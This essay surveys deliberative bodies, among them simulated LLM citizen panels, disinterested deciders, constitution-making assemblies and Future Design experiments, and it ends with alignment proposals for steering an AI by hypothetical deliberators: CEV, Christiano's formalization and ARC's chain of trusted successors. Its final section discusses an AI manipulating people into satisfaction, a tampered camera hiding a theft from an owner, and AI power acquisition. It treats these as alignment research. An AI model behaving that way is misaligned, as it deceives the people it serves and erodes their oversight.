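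*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to measure the problem, using the gap between simulated and real answers to work out how many simulated answers an analyst can use before the result looks more certain than it is. For yes-or-no questions, that number is roughly how many real respondents the model is worth. It is also a better guide to what a simulated majority means than the number of personas, because the Condorcet jury theorem gives little reason to trust a majority of voters who make the same mistakes.

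### What simulations can be used for

A simulation does not have to resemble the public if the people who receive its output can judge it for themselves. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments. Over three rounds, their agents went from giving about two distinct reasons each to about four, and three-quarters of them gave reasons for both sides. An organiser could run such a debate on a draft briefing book to look for missing topics. In 2017, this might have shown that the Korean booklet lacked material on help for people living near the plant.

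*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) also recommends simulated debates as a cheap way to explore arguments before involving real people. It favours letting the agents answer in their own words, because a fixed list of options leaves out people's reasons. How useful these debates are depends on whether the agents raise the arguments that people would raise, and Jang and colleagues had no data to test that. The argument that matters most to people in Ulsan could be one that hardly any model produces.

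Simulated assemblies could also be used for practice. A trainee moderator could interrupt a simulated discussion, see what happens and try again, without taking up real members' time. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), students practise finding consensus with personas based on interviews with 90 real people. A student drafts a policy, sees how many of the 90 would probably support it, and can play recordings of them explaining their views. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear these explanations reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support. They also wrote proposals that acknowledged more viewpoints.

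The system predicted the interviewees' real positions with 82% accuracy, but those positions were on two policies that the interviewer had discussed with them. Its predictions for the students' new proposals are harder to check. This matters less in a classroom than in a ministry, because a wrong prediction in class deprives a student of some practice but does not change anybody's wages.

Flechtner distinguishes a tool from an "epistemic agent", whose reasoning a group treats as having weight of its own. A model that summarises evidence, translates or suggests an overlooked consideration is a tool, because people still decide what counts as a good reason. A council that counts the votes of simulated citizens is treating the model as an epistemic agent.

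Supporters of substitution can reply that the realistic alternative is often no consultation at all. A small town cannot pay for a citizens' assembly on its bus routes, and a health ministry facing a new virus may have to decide within days. A simulation takes minutes, and even a rough one might remind officials of people they had forgotten. This is a strong argument for running the simulation, but a weaker one for treating its result as the public's verdict. The town could still hold a meeting or survey a few hundred residents, but officials who have a polished report from a simulated assembly may feel they no longer need to. This risk is greatest for groups that are hard to recruit, because simulating them is much easier than persuading them to take part.

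Even a good forecast can't perform some functions of deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises engineers for preferring the "efficient aggregation of preformed beliefs". Members of human mini-publics gain knowledge and political confidence from debating, which nobody gains from a debate among personas, so a cheaper way of collecting opinions isn't necessarily an improvement. Pressly's *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how AI affects the experience of citizenship and civic education. Citizens also use public argument to form new demands and organise around them. A persona can state a grievance, but it can't then join a campaign or vote against the government.

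A mini-public of a few hundred people gives these benefits to very few citizens, so losing the benefits is a modest objection to replacing one panel. It is a more serious objection to replacing elections, public hearings and ordinary political argument.

### Accuracy and authority

Suppose somebody solves all the technical problems, and for 20 years a simulation predicts the result of every human panel to within a percentage point. The government could then save the cost of the next panel by adopting the simulation's answer. Whether the public would have to accept that answer depends on why it should accept a human panel's.

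If a panel matters only because it shows what an informed public would think, as Fishkin's argument suggests, a perfect simulation of the panel is just as good, since it provides the same information and costs less. Anyone who still thinks the human panel has more authority must believe that its authority comes partly from something other than the information.

One possible difference between a human assembly and a simulated one is that human members decide, while a simulation only predicts what they would decide. Even if we were certain how a jury would vote, a court could not convict anyone on that basis. Similarly, a right to decide doesn't depend on being unpredictable, so a woman who has voted for the same party all her life keeps her right to vote even if everyone knows how she will use it.

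Lawyers have a related dispute. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, discuss proposals to use language models as evidence of what ordinary people take the words of a law to mean. According to a Berkman Klein Center summary (2025), their chief objection is that this replaces the judge's own decision about what the law is with people's combined opinions, or a model's prediction of them. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls accuracy an "easy" problem of AI in law because we can at least imagine solving it, and says the hard problem is whether law made by AI can have the normative legitimacy of law made by people.

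The comparison with juries and voters supports the members of a panel more than it supports everyone else. Replacing the Korean panel with a simulation would have taken a decision away from 471 people. Other South Koreans would have lost only a tiny chance of being selected, and they had no vote on the reactors either way. A critic such as Lafont could say that neither the panel nor the simulation has the right to bind the rest of the country, and that a perfect simulation only makes this easier to see.

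The simulation could more easily pass Estlund's test, provided that reasonable people who distrust language models could accept it. But they would need a way to check its predictions. Twenty years of correct predictions are persuasive only because human panels kept producing results to compare them with. If governments stopped holding panels, nobody would notice when public values or the model changed and the predictions began to fail. A company that updated the model could also change the country's decisions without knowing it.

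A perfectly accurate simulation would therefore be very good evidence, and officials should take it into account. They could use it to choose which questions deserve a real assembly, or to flag a panel for closer review when its result differs sharply from the forecast. If they act on the simulation alone, they should present the decision as their own and the forecast as one of their reasons, as they would with an opinion poll.

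## Deciders who do not live with the result, and bodies that dissolve

An official who acts on a forecast can lose her job if the decision turns out badly. Members of a temporary panel do not face that risk, and some may never feel the effects of their decisions.

### Special stakes and shared ones

The main argument for uninvolved deciders is that people bend rules in their own favour. Czarnik's *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* reports a 2005 laboratory experiment in which subjects judged what division of income would be fair without knowing their own position, and then made choices that affected their own earnings. Most abandoned the fairness norm once their money was at stake.

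Some delegates to the Philadelphia convention, which wrote the US Constitution in 1787, faced a similar temptation because they held government debt that the new government might take on. Oliver Ellsworth, who owned only federal debt, argued that it should take on only federal debt. Gouverneur Morris claimed to have deliberately bought none so that he could argue for repayment with more propriety. Both examples come from the political theorist Elster's *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*.

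But people with nothing to lose from a decision may put less effort into it. Elster warns that they may also lack interest in the task. Outsiders may also not know where the problems are. The Korean panel, which excluded the plant's neighbours, heard little about helping them.

A further objection is that people who have to obey their own rules have a reason not to make them oppressive. At the Philadelphia convention, Elbridge Gerry proposed limiting the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic states. Roger Sherman replied that the delegates' children and grandchildren were as likely to live in the new states as in the old (Elster 1995, *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*). George Mason also opposed the limit, on grounds of fairness alone, but Sherman's argument could also persuade a delegate who cared mostly about his own family.

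These arguments involve different kinds of stake. Ellsworth's bonds gave him an interest that most Americans did not share, whereas nearly everyone's grandchildren might move west. Ideally, a body would exclude special interests like Ellsworth's and keep shared ones. Elster mentions one way to do this, though he admits it is unrealistic. A constitution could take effect only some years after its adoption, so that its framers would have to live under it but could not know, while writing it, how it would affect them. A large civic lottery partly achieves this, because few of its members are likely to have an unusual stake in the question, while AI personas have neither a special stake nor a shared one.

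### How uninvolved people divide money

Economists have studied how people decide when they have no stake in the result by asking "spectators" to divide money between strangers. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) recruited 880 Americans online to do an encryption task for five minutes, and paired them at random. One worker in each pair won $6 and the other got nothing. In some pairs the worker who had completed more of the task won, and in others a coin toss decided.

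The spectators were 271 MBA students at Cornell University. They knew how each winner had won, and could move any part of the $6 to the loser in steps of 50 cents. Each student made three decisions, one of which the researchers carried out.

The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how much inequality the students left. For two people, this is the gap between their payments divided by the total, so it is 0 when the split is equal and 1 when the winner keeps everything. The table compares the students with representative samples of Americans from four other studies. The dollar amounts show a split of $6 that would produce each score.

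| Spectators | Winner chosen by luck | Winner chosen by performance |
|---|---|---|
| Representative US samples | 0.29 ($3.87 and $2.13) | 0.57 ($4.71 and $1.29) |
| MBA students | 0.43 ($4.29 and $1.71) | 0.61 ($4.83 and $1.17) |

Neither group had any money at stake, yet the students left lucky winners with much more than the other group did. They also cared more about waste. When the loser received only 50 cents for every dollar taken from a lucky winner, the Gini coefficient of the payouts the students chose rose by 0.21, whereas earlier studies of representative samples found almost no response to such a loss.

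Spectators in different countries disagree too. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. A later experiment covered more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to *Fairness across the world* (2020), an early presentation of the project, spectators everywhere made decisions about workers from the same online pool, so differences between the workers could not explain differences between countries. In the published results, *Fairness Across the World* (2026), Ingvild Almås and colleagues found that countries differ largely over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck.

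Having no stake makes people impartial between the two workers, but they can still disagree about what is fair. If a government gave a tax question to a panel of experts because they had nothing to gain, their professional background could still affect the answer as much as self-interest would have. It therefore matters whether a panel resembles the public, even when its members are disinterested. The experiments leave out most of what makes real decisions difficult, since the spectators had all the relevant facts on one screen and could not ruin anyone by choosing badly.

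### Speaking for people who are not yet born

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For the Korean reactors, this would include the residents of Ulsan, perhaps people across the sea in Japan, and everyone who will live near the plant or its waste in the next century.

The principle is hard to apply even to living people, because who is affected depends partly on what the body decides. Cancelling the reactors might have meant burning more gas near some other town. It is harder still to apply to future people, because today's choices also influence who will be born, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Future people also cannot appoint, instruct or dismiss a representative. Wales has a Commissioner for Future Generations to represent them, but living politicians appoint the commissioner and could abolish the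 post.

A proxy for future people therefore cannot claim their permission, as an AI delegate can claim its user's permission. The proxy can still make living people take future people's interests more seriously, and a Japanese research programme called Future Design has tested ways of doing this.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) describes the original experiment, in which groups of three students took turns in a chain. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. For the first group, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. If a group chose A, both options paid the next group 900 yen less, while choosing B left them unchanged. Five groups that all chose A would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, while five that all chose B would receive 2,700 each.

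In 7 of the 12 chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although her own pay still depended on her group's choice. These groups chose the sustainable option, B, 21 times out of 35 (60%), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28%) for groups without such a spokesperson.

The spokespeople also seem to have influenced the other members of their groups, 54% of whom favoured option B by the end, compared with 28% of members in groups without a spokesperson. The difference was clearest in groups where at least one member had scored as less than fully "prosocial" on a questionnaire about sharing. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson chose B, compared with none of the nine without one.

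Of the 33 spokespeople whose final opinion was clear, 10 favoured option A, against the interests of the people they were supposed to represent. The later groups could do nothing about it.

The evidence is also weaker than 60 groups would suggest, because the groups formed only 12 chains and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want.

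The method did not work everywhere. *Future design* (Saijo 2025), a review by one of the programme's founders, reports that adding a spokesperson made no difference in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where about 30% of groups chose the sustainable option with or without one. The researchers then had all three members imagine that they were the next generation and decide what they would want the present one to choose. The members then chose again as themselves, and took a majority vote if their two choices differed. This raised the share choosing the sustainable option to over 80%. Perhaps people find it harder to dismiss a request they have just made themselves than one from a colleague who speaks for the future.

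Other plausible ideas did worse. Saijo writes that laboratory tests have not shown any benefit from Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes on behalf of their children, or from a veil of ignorance like the one Rawls imagined.

The Japanese town of Yahaba tried the approach on real policy in 2015. Some residents planned for 2060 from the present, while others put on traditional festival coats and imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. The present-day group worried about having too few nursing homes, and the imaginary future residents proposed turning a local mountain into a park dedicated to a famous author. In a later session on the water supply, residents proposed raising their own water rates, and the town raised them. The higher rates were a real sacrifice, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether an ordinary meeting would have recommended them too.

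In the laboratory, everyone also knows that later groups want more money, but real proxies have to guess what the people they represent will want. Someone speaking for the South Koreans of 2080 might defend the reactors because they burn no fossil fuel, or oppose them because of the waste. A proxy can raise arguments that the panel would otherwise miss, but if two proxies disagree, nobody can ask the people of 2080 which one is right.

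### Why constitution-makers should disband

Ordinary politicians have to live with their decisions in another sense, because they may later hold the powers they create. Elster argues that a body that helps write a constitution tends to give itself an important role in it, and he calls the motive for doing so institutional interest.

In 1995 Elster tested this idea on the constitutions that Eastern European countries wrote after communism. The assemblies that wrote them were all also ordinary parliaments, so if the idea was right, they would have favoured parliament over the president and the courts. They did make presidents fairly weak, except in Poland, where round-table talks had created the office earlier. They usually gave the new parliament the same number of chambers as they had themselves. Most also left parliament free to amend the constitution without a referendum.

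But many of them created strong constitutional courts, which had taken no part in the drafting and could overrule parliament. Institutional interest does not explain those courts, so its influence is only a tendency. A few clauses served members' personal interests. The Czech drafters gave members of parliament such broad immunity that, in Elster's words, "they used the constitution to get rid of traffic penalties."

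Elster therefore recommends that a special assembly write the constitution and then disband, and that parliament have no central role in ratifying it. This also saves time, because a body that governs a country while designing its institutions will be interrupted in both tasks.

Mini-publics have this advantage from the start. The 471 Koreans could not give themselves seats on an energy board, and their panel had no future powers to expand. An exception would be a citizens' assembly deciding whether the country should have more citizens' assemblies.

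### France's self-denying assembly

Members of a body that will disband may still be tempted to serve their own interests if they can later take up the posts they design. At the Philadelphia convention, Benjamin Franklin supported a motion that senators receive no salary, noting that several younger delegates would probably become senators. The motion failed by six votes to five.

The French assembly that wrote the constitution of 1791 barred its own members from the first legislature under it. The king had summoned them in 1789 as representatives of the clergy, the nobility and everyone else, mainly to raise money. Many arrived with voting instructions from their constituents, which the assembly decided to ignore. While it wrote the constitution, it also passed ordinary laws and increasingly ran the country. Maximilien Robespierre proposed the bar on 16 May 1791, and the assembly agreed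 unanimously.

Elster cites a biographer's description of some members as "drunk with disinterestedness", but suspects that many simply feared looking selfish. In either case, a ban can remove a motive only if members know about it before they decide, and this one came too late to affect the most important choices. In September 1789, the assembly had already voted for a single chamber and for a royal veto that could only delay laws. Members could still hope to sit in the new chamber when they cast those votes, and some voted out of fear, because radicals were circulating their opponents' names in Paris.

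The new legislature met in October 1791 without anyone who had written the constitution, because they were barred from serving in it. When the king began vetoing laws that winter, the people who had designed the veto were not there to explain or revise it, and the constitution barred the next two legislatures from proposing amendments. An uprising overthrew the king in August 1792, and the constitution collapsed after less than a year. War and distrust of the king probably mattered more than the ban on serving, but the assembly that wrote the constitution had made its mistakes unusually hard to repair. Robespierre returned to national office that September, since the ban covered only one legislature.

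In the United States, by contrast, James Madison, a leading drafter of the Constitution, won a seat in the first Congress and introduced the amendments that became the Bill of Rights, which the original Constitution lacked. Under a rule like Robespierre's, someone else would have had to introduce them.

### Substitutes for elections

The prospect of an election makes politicians more careful, and the election itself lets voters correct them. A body that dissolves needs other ways to make its members careful and to let people correct what it decided.

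Publishing a body's reasons may help when its members don't live with the result. Saijo reports that in a field version of the Future Design game in Nepal, 64% of participants chose sustainable options when nobody recorded their reasons, compared with 85% when the researchers publicised the reasons and preserved them for later generations. People apparently care what others will think of them, even if those others can't punish them.

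Reasons also help later decision-makers see when a conclusion is out of date. If the Korean panel backed the reactors because renewable energy could not yet replace them, as one analyst suggested, a future government can check whether that is still true.

But too much openness can stop members from changing their minds. The Philadelphia convention met in secret, and Madison said afterwards that delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to stick to it. Elster found no publicly expressed change of opinion in the records of the French assembly, but may have missed some in more than 20,000 pages. Secrecy also makes it easier to trade favours. Elster recommends private committees and public plenary sessions, which would not satisfy people like Ballangé, who want deliberations open to outsiders throughout.

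Bans on later office remove a temptation, but they do not make anyone explain or correct a decision. Members of a mini-public are more likely to be tempted by a job with a company that has a stake in the outcome. An organiser could forbid members of a reactor panel to work for the plant's operator for five years, which would be no burden to most of them.

Another possibility is to call the members back, as when France's citizens' convention on climate met again to assess the government's response. Members know what they meant by a recommendation, so they can tell when officials have watered it down. They are less suited to judging whether the recommendation was a mistake, because they may be too proud to admit it.

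A planned second meeting might also help members keep their promises to one another. Elster (2015) notes that vote trades are harder to enforce in assemblies that meet only to write a constitution and then disband. At Philadelphia, the large states accepted equal representation in the Senate in return for denying it the right to introduce or amend bills on taxes and spending, but the right to amend them was later restored. In a parliament, the large states could have retaliated when voting on the next bill.

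A successor panel, drawn by a new lottery, has no pride invested in the old decision. The idea dates back at least to August 1789, when three leading members of the French assembly offered a rival a compromise that included regular conventions to revise the constitution, but he refused it. But a new panel may disagree with the old one by chance. Suppose the public would split 52% to 48% after deliberating. Even if every panel of 160 were a fair sample, about three in ten would side with the minority. Reversing policy each time would waste a lot of money, so the rules might let a successor panel overturn a decision only by a clear margin, or only if it identifies what has changed.

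### How long a decision should last

An expiry date goes further than any of these, because the decision lapses unless somebody renews it. Thomas Jefferson, then American minister in Paris, proposed expiry dates for all laws in September 1789, a few days before the French assembly voted on the veto. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another.

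In the extract published by the University of Chicago Press, Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members all turn 21 together and live for another 34 years. He argues that the earth belongs to them for that time, so they may not take on debts that would take longer to repay, because the earth would then belong to the dead. Real generations overlap, so he uses mortality tables to work out how long it would take for most of the adults alive at a given moment to die. He gets about 19 years. Enforcing a law after that would be "an act of force", a phrase quoted in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Thomas Jefferson*. With modern lifespans, the same calculation would give something like 35 years.

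In a reply printed in *Jefferson* (1999), a collection of Jefferson's political writings, Madison doubted that the doctrine was compatible with "the course of human affairs". The dead leave improvements as well as debts, and the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises Madison as arguing that the living owe something for the improvements they benefit from. He also feared that property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry, and thought that people tacitly accept the laws they choose not to repeal.

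Jefferson had already answered that last point in his letter, arguing that being able to repeal a law is not as good as having it expire, because factions and unequal representation can keep a majority from getting its way. Elster's work on constitutions supports this. An assembly can usually adopt a constitution by a simple majority, but later generations often need a larger majority to change it. If 51% adopt a rule that only two-thirds can amend, 34% can later keep it in force even if everyone else wants to change it.

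This objection is particularly strong against a body that has dissolved, since its members can no longer revise their decision on everyone's behalf. It is a reason to give a panel's decision an expiry date, or at least a fixed date for review by simple majority, whenever the decision would otherwise be hard to undo. A parliament or court would have to enforce the date, because the panel will no longer exist.

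Madison's worry about property applies more strongly to decisions that people rely on. Under a 19-year limit, the Korean panel's decision would lapse in 2036, when the first of the two reactors will have run for about ten years of its 60-year design life. Investors who expected the decision to lapse then might never have finished the reactor. A tax or a speed limit can expire without much waste, but a decision to build a power station, a dam or a nuclear waste site needs a longer term. Since later generations can do less to correct such a decision, a body should also need stronger support to make it, such as a large majority, agreement between two separate panels, or ratification.

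South Koreans who use the plant's electricity in 2070 will get something in return for the risk. People born after the plant closes will inherit the used fuel but none of the power, so under Madison's idea of a debt for benefits they owe nothing. While the plant is still running, the people who use its electricity should therefore set aside enough money to dispose of the fuel, which Jefferson's rule about debts would also require.

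## Hypothetical deliberators whose verdict would steer an AI system

Anyone who gives a powerful AI system a lasting goal has to guess what people will want in the future, because the system could go on pursuing the goal long after its designers would have changed their minds. Supporters of indirect normativity would avoid this guess by leaving the choice of goal to hypothetical deliberators, whose conclusion the AI would have to predict.

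The name is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts the approach with specifying an AI's values directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives it a simple form. If *w* is a possible world, meaning one complete way that things could turn out, then

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI should choose the action whose possible results, weighted by probability, have the highest average value of U. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "idealised process of reflection" means, and proposals interpret it very differently.

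### Why leave the goal to a deliberation

Designers who state an AI's values directly may make their own mistakes permanent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) complains that people who propose a few great moral principles for AI hardly ever ask what would happen if they chose the wrong ones. Many people alive in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he suspects that later generations will be just as appalled by something we now consider harmless. A list of principles will also leave things out. An AI whose only principle was to protect people from harm, for example, might do so by taking away their liberty.

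The designers could instead ask living people to rate possible futures, but people can only rate what they understand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, point out that deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might require concepts nobody has yet. An AI that searched for the future with the highest rating might find one that looks good only to people who don't understand it.

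Often the AI could wait until people had thought a question through. But some choices are urgent or hard to reverse, and for those it would need to estimate what people would eventually have said.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is A but his volition is B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

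Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, as far as those wishes agree. Fred's diamond shows why it matters what people would want if they knew more. To show why it matters what people wish they were like, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. An AI that could see all this should not count the murder as something Fred wants. The last condition, growing up together, makes CEV a kind of deliberation, because people change their minds by living and arguing with one another. The AI therefore has to predict a whole society, not just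 billions of people thinking alone.

Fred's future wishes may be unpredictable, contradictory, or so far from his present outlook that he could not understand them even if someone explained them. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be much more cautious about saying yes based on predictions of such wishes than about saying no. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. In his view, the AI should not encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

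Agreement does not mean a simple majority, so a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%.

Yudkowsky was revising these rules within two days. He worried that if the AI had to begin by seeking compromises, people would struggle to remove that requirement, because they would have to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore treats CEV mainly as a way of choosing its own replacement, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

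People's wishes might not converge. Yudkowsky suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out, since enemies want opposite things, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. But if most of the world disliked the same small minority, that dislike would add up too. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, and that his design would not prevent this.

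Learning can also change what people want so much that it is hard to call the result their own wish. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a simulated grid of cells will develop. If education turned the first person into the second, the verdict would come from someone with concerns the hunter-gatherer never had. The order in which a person encountered arguments could also affect her conclusions. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should leave options open where its predictions diverge, and shut down safely if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict. This is a sensible precaution, but CEV might then give no verdict on the questions that divide people most.

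### A person with unlimited time

Yudkowsky described what he wanted an AI to do but not how to specify it. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, attempted a precise definition. He believed it was the first exact statement of a goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" if an AI pursues it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

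In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Record how a real person responds to many situations, and define a model of her as the simplest one that fits the record.
2. Imagine the modelled person in a favourable environment, with ample time and an extremely powerful computer.
3. Let her work out, by whatever means she likes, how to score the things that might happen in the real world.
4. Give the AI the goal of achieving the highest score under her rule.

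One critic compared this approach to tackling global warming by building a city on the moon and asking its inhabitants to solve the problem. The reply was that the AI only has to predict what the inhabitants would decide, which doesn't require building the city. In much the same way, we can predict that a competent accountant with a free afternoon would find a mistake in a short column of figures.

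The modelled person's answer would be much harder to predict than the accountant's. Christiano later worried that an AI might be clever enough to gain power in the real world but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also thought a person in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

### A chain of trusted successors

The 2021 proposal, from the Alignment Research Center, stays closer to ordinary life. The group was studying how to make an AI report what it knows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond, and a camera shows the diamond in place only because someone has tampered with it. The AI's predictions take the tampering into account, but its owner sees only the reassuring picture.

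Suppose researchers could get an AI to truthfully answer plain questions, such as whether a person has eaten or been replaced by a double. Its answers still wouldn't settle whether a distant future is good. Christiano and colleagues suggest addressing that question by letting each person choose whom to trust next.

Let H0 be a person living today, and let T(h, x) be how much person *h* would trust person *x* to make decisions, once the AI had answered *h*'s questions about *x*. The candidates are all the people in the futures that the AI is considering, including future versions of *h*. Then

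H1 = the person x with the highest T(H0, x),

H2 = the person x with the highest T(H1, x),

and so on. H1 does not exist yet, so the AI has to predict her choice. After many steps the chain reaches a final judge, and the AI takes the action whose results it predicts this judge would like best.

Suppose an AI has to decide whether to mine a distant moon where a probe has found strange living things. The table shows an invented chain of three steps, with trust scores out of 10.

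| Who chooses | One candidate | Another candidate | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0, today | Herself tomorrow, if the AI locks the door and she has dinner (9) | Herself tomorrow, if it leaves the door unlocked and she misses dinner (4) | H1, who has had dinner |
| H1 | Herself after years of studying biology (8) | Herself after joining a sect that bans its critics' books (3) | H2, who has studied |
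| H2 | Herself a year later (7) | A colleague who has learned to tell whether unfamiliar creatures can suffer (9) | H3, the colleague |

H3 examines the evidence and concludes that the creatures can suffer. She would rate mining at 2 and leaving the moon alone at 8, so the AI leaves it alone. H0 couldn't have made this judgement, but she only had to compare two versions of tomorrow. In the proposal, each judgement covers roughly the next 24 hours, so H1's years of study would really take thousands of steps.

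An AI today could hardly know what H3 will discover about alien biology, but Christiano and colleagues reply that it doesn't need to. Suppose it thinks the creatures are as likely to matter as not. Mining at once would score 2 if they matter and 9 if they don't, an average of 5.5. Waiting, with a ship ready to leave, might score 8 if they matter and 7 if they don't, an average of 7.5, so the AI can choose to wait without knowing whether they matter. In general, it would try to keep people safe, acquire resources and influence that it could use in many ways, and let people work out what they want. Philosophers have discussed a similar pause for all of humanity, called the long reflection.

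This plan assumes that the AI can keep people safe while it gathers influence, and that they are content for it to postpone most large decisions, which they might not be. An AI that acquires power to use later on people's behalf may look much like one that acquires power for itself. Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI needs to plan this far ahead only if it is competing with a hostile AI.

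Small errors could also build up along the chain. If each daily handover had a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong and nobody repaired the damage, the chain would have a 69% chance of being sound after a year and less than a 3% chance after ten. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already face it in ordinary life, where their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. But in ordinary life, friends, critics and opponents who have followed different paths can point out a mistake. A chain that starts from one person has that protection only if the people in it choose to keep it.

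### Questions from a critic

In an online discussion, a critic asked Christiano how the chain improved on his 2012 version. Christiano answered that the AI would now need to make only easy predictions about people and predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. The people would also live in the real world under their AI's protection. Ideally, none of them would ever have reason to think that they existed only in a forecast and that their job was to define an AI's goal.

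The critic doubted that the predictions would be easy. Each person in the chain picks a favourite successor, who might live in a future the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can seek power by studying likely futures, so it may have no idea how people would think in an improbable one full of unfamiliar things. Christiano replied that he had in mind successors very similar to the people who will really exist. He was wary of stranger ones, because they would be harder to predict and might behave oddly. He added that the AI would reason only in general terms even about familiar successors, and could not predict what they would say.

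The critic then asked how the AI would get an opinion from the final judge, who would be busy with her own life and problems. The AI could copy her into a virtual room, explain H0's situation and ask for advice. But the copy would then know that she was not living in the real world, which the new version was supposed to prevent. She might stop taking the task seriously, or use her answer to bargain for her survival.

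Christiano's solution was to ask people only about their own future. Each person would say what she wanted to happen next, as if instructing her AI, without having to judge a very different world. But by then the AI might be unable to help. Suppose it failed to acquire resources years earlier and nobody noticed until people asked for something it couldn't deliver. The AI making the forecast today would treat their disappointment as evidence against this path, go back to an earlier point in the forecast and consider another. The people in the forecast would not know this was about to happen, so they would have no reason to distort their answers.

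He conceded that this could not work perfectly. People in the forecast might grow wiser and realise that something in their past had been a mistake. If they said so, the AI would choose a different path and their world would never exist. Anyone who cared mostly about her own life might therefore keep quiet.

Christiano distinguished two versions of the problem. In one, people regret how their own early deliberation went, which is a problem for every proposal of this kind. In the other, they notice that the AI behaved badly but claim to be satisfied because they don't want to undo their own lives, which is a problem more specific to the chain. He thought that many other ways of defining values had even worse problems of this sort, and that some avoided them only by leaving the meaning of "values" vague.

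### Judges who want their own world to exist

Christiano and colleagues want someone who does not live in a possible world to judge it. Suppose an AI can spend ten years building up resources, which people would rate 8 out of 10, or waste those years and then talk everyone into being delighted. People who saw the second plan clearly would rate it 2. But if the inhabitants of each world rate their own, the delighted ones may rate theirs 10, and the AI will do better by manipulating them. If someone in a different possible future rates both plans after questioning the AI about them, the inhabitants' delight no longer raises the score, and the honest plan gets 8 while the manipulative one gets 2.

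However, a judge who compares possible worlds may find her own among them. Suppose she lives in a future where the AI made an early mistake, and she privately rates that future 5 and a future without the mistake 8. An honest answer would steer the AI towards the second future, where she and her children do not exist. If their existence is worth four extra points to her, she rates her own world 9, above the other's 8, and the AI makes the mistake.

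If judges in every possible future endorsed their own world, their verdicts would show only which world they lived in. The AI would also lose its reason to acquire resources, because people would endorse their world either way. The designers could restore that reason by rewarding the AI for people's satisfaction with their own world, but this would bring back the incentive to manipulate them. Hiding from the judges which world is theirs might help, but Christiano warned that they might look for clues.

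Unlike deciders with nothing at stake, these judges have their own lives at stake. To say that their recommendation turned out badly, they would have to wish that their lives had not happened, whereas an ordinary panel member would risk only some embarrassment.

### Drift in a closed deliberation

Honest judges could still be the product of a deliberation that went wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on how AI systems could learn human values, objects that we can already foresee some of these failures. Social pressure inside the group could turn harmful, an environment that was supposed to be ideal could warp people, or they could choose a future that is attractive only on the surface. Armstrong argues that if we can describe such failures from outside, we can't *define* human values as whatever the process produces, since we already know how its answer could be wrong.

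One reply is that the people inside could foresee and prevent any failure that we can anticipate, for example by running risky experiments in a sealed-off part of their world and watching from outside. Armstrong calls this an almost completely general answer, because we could dismiss any problem by leaving it to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these dangers himself and did not trust other people to do so, however idealised they were. The people inside might also notice a danger only after it had altered their judgement. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone raised the alarm, but also create more of the social pressures that worry him.

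Another reply is that the designers don't need a complete theory of human values. They only need to identify the most important considerations, make sure the participants know them, and leave the rest to the deliberation. This seems the most reasonable position, though someone still has to decide which considerations those are.

A third commenter asked why anyone should expect us to do better now than our successors would later. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us today much better than those on imaginary people, and agree more with our present values than with whatever values they might acquire. He would therefore settle as much as possible about values now and leave technical problems for later. This is a strong point against a process that runs out of sight for a simulated thousand years. But Yudkowsky's example of the buses counts against Armstrong's argument, because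 a person in 1800 could have given the same reason for trusting the values of 1800.

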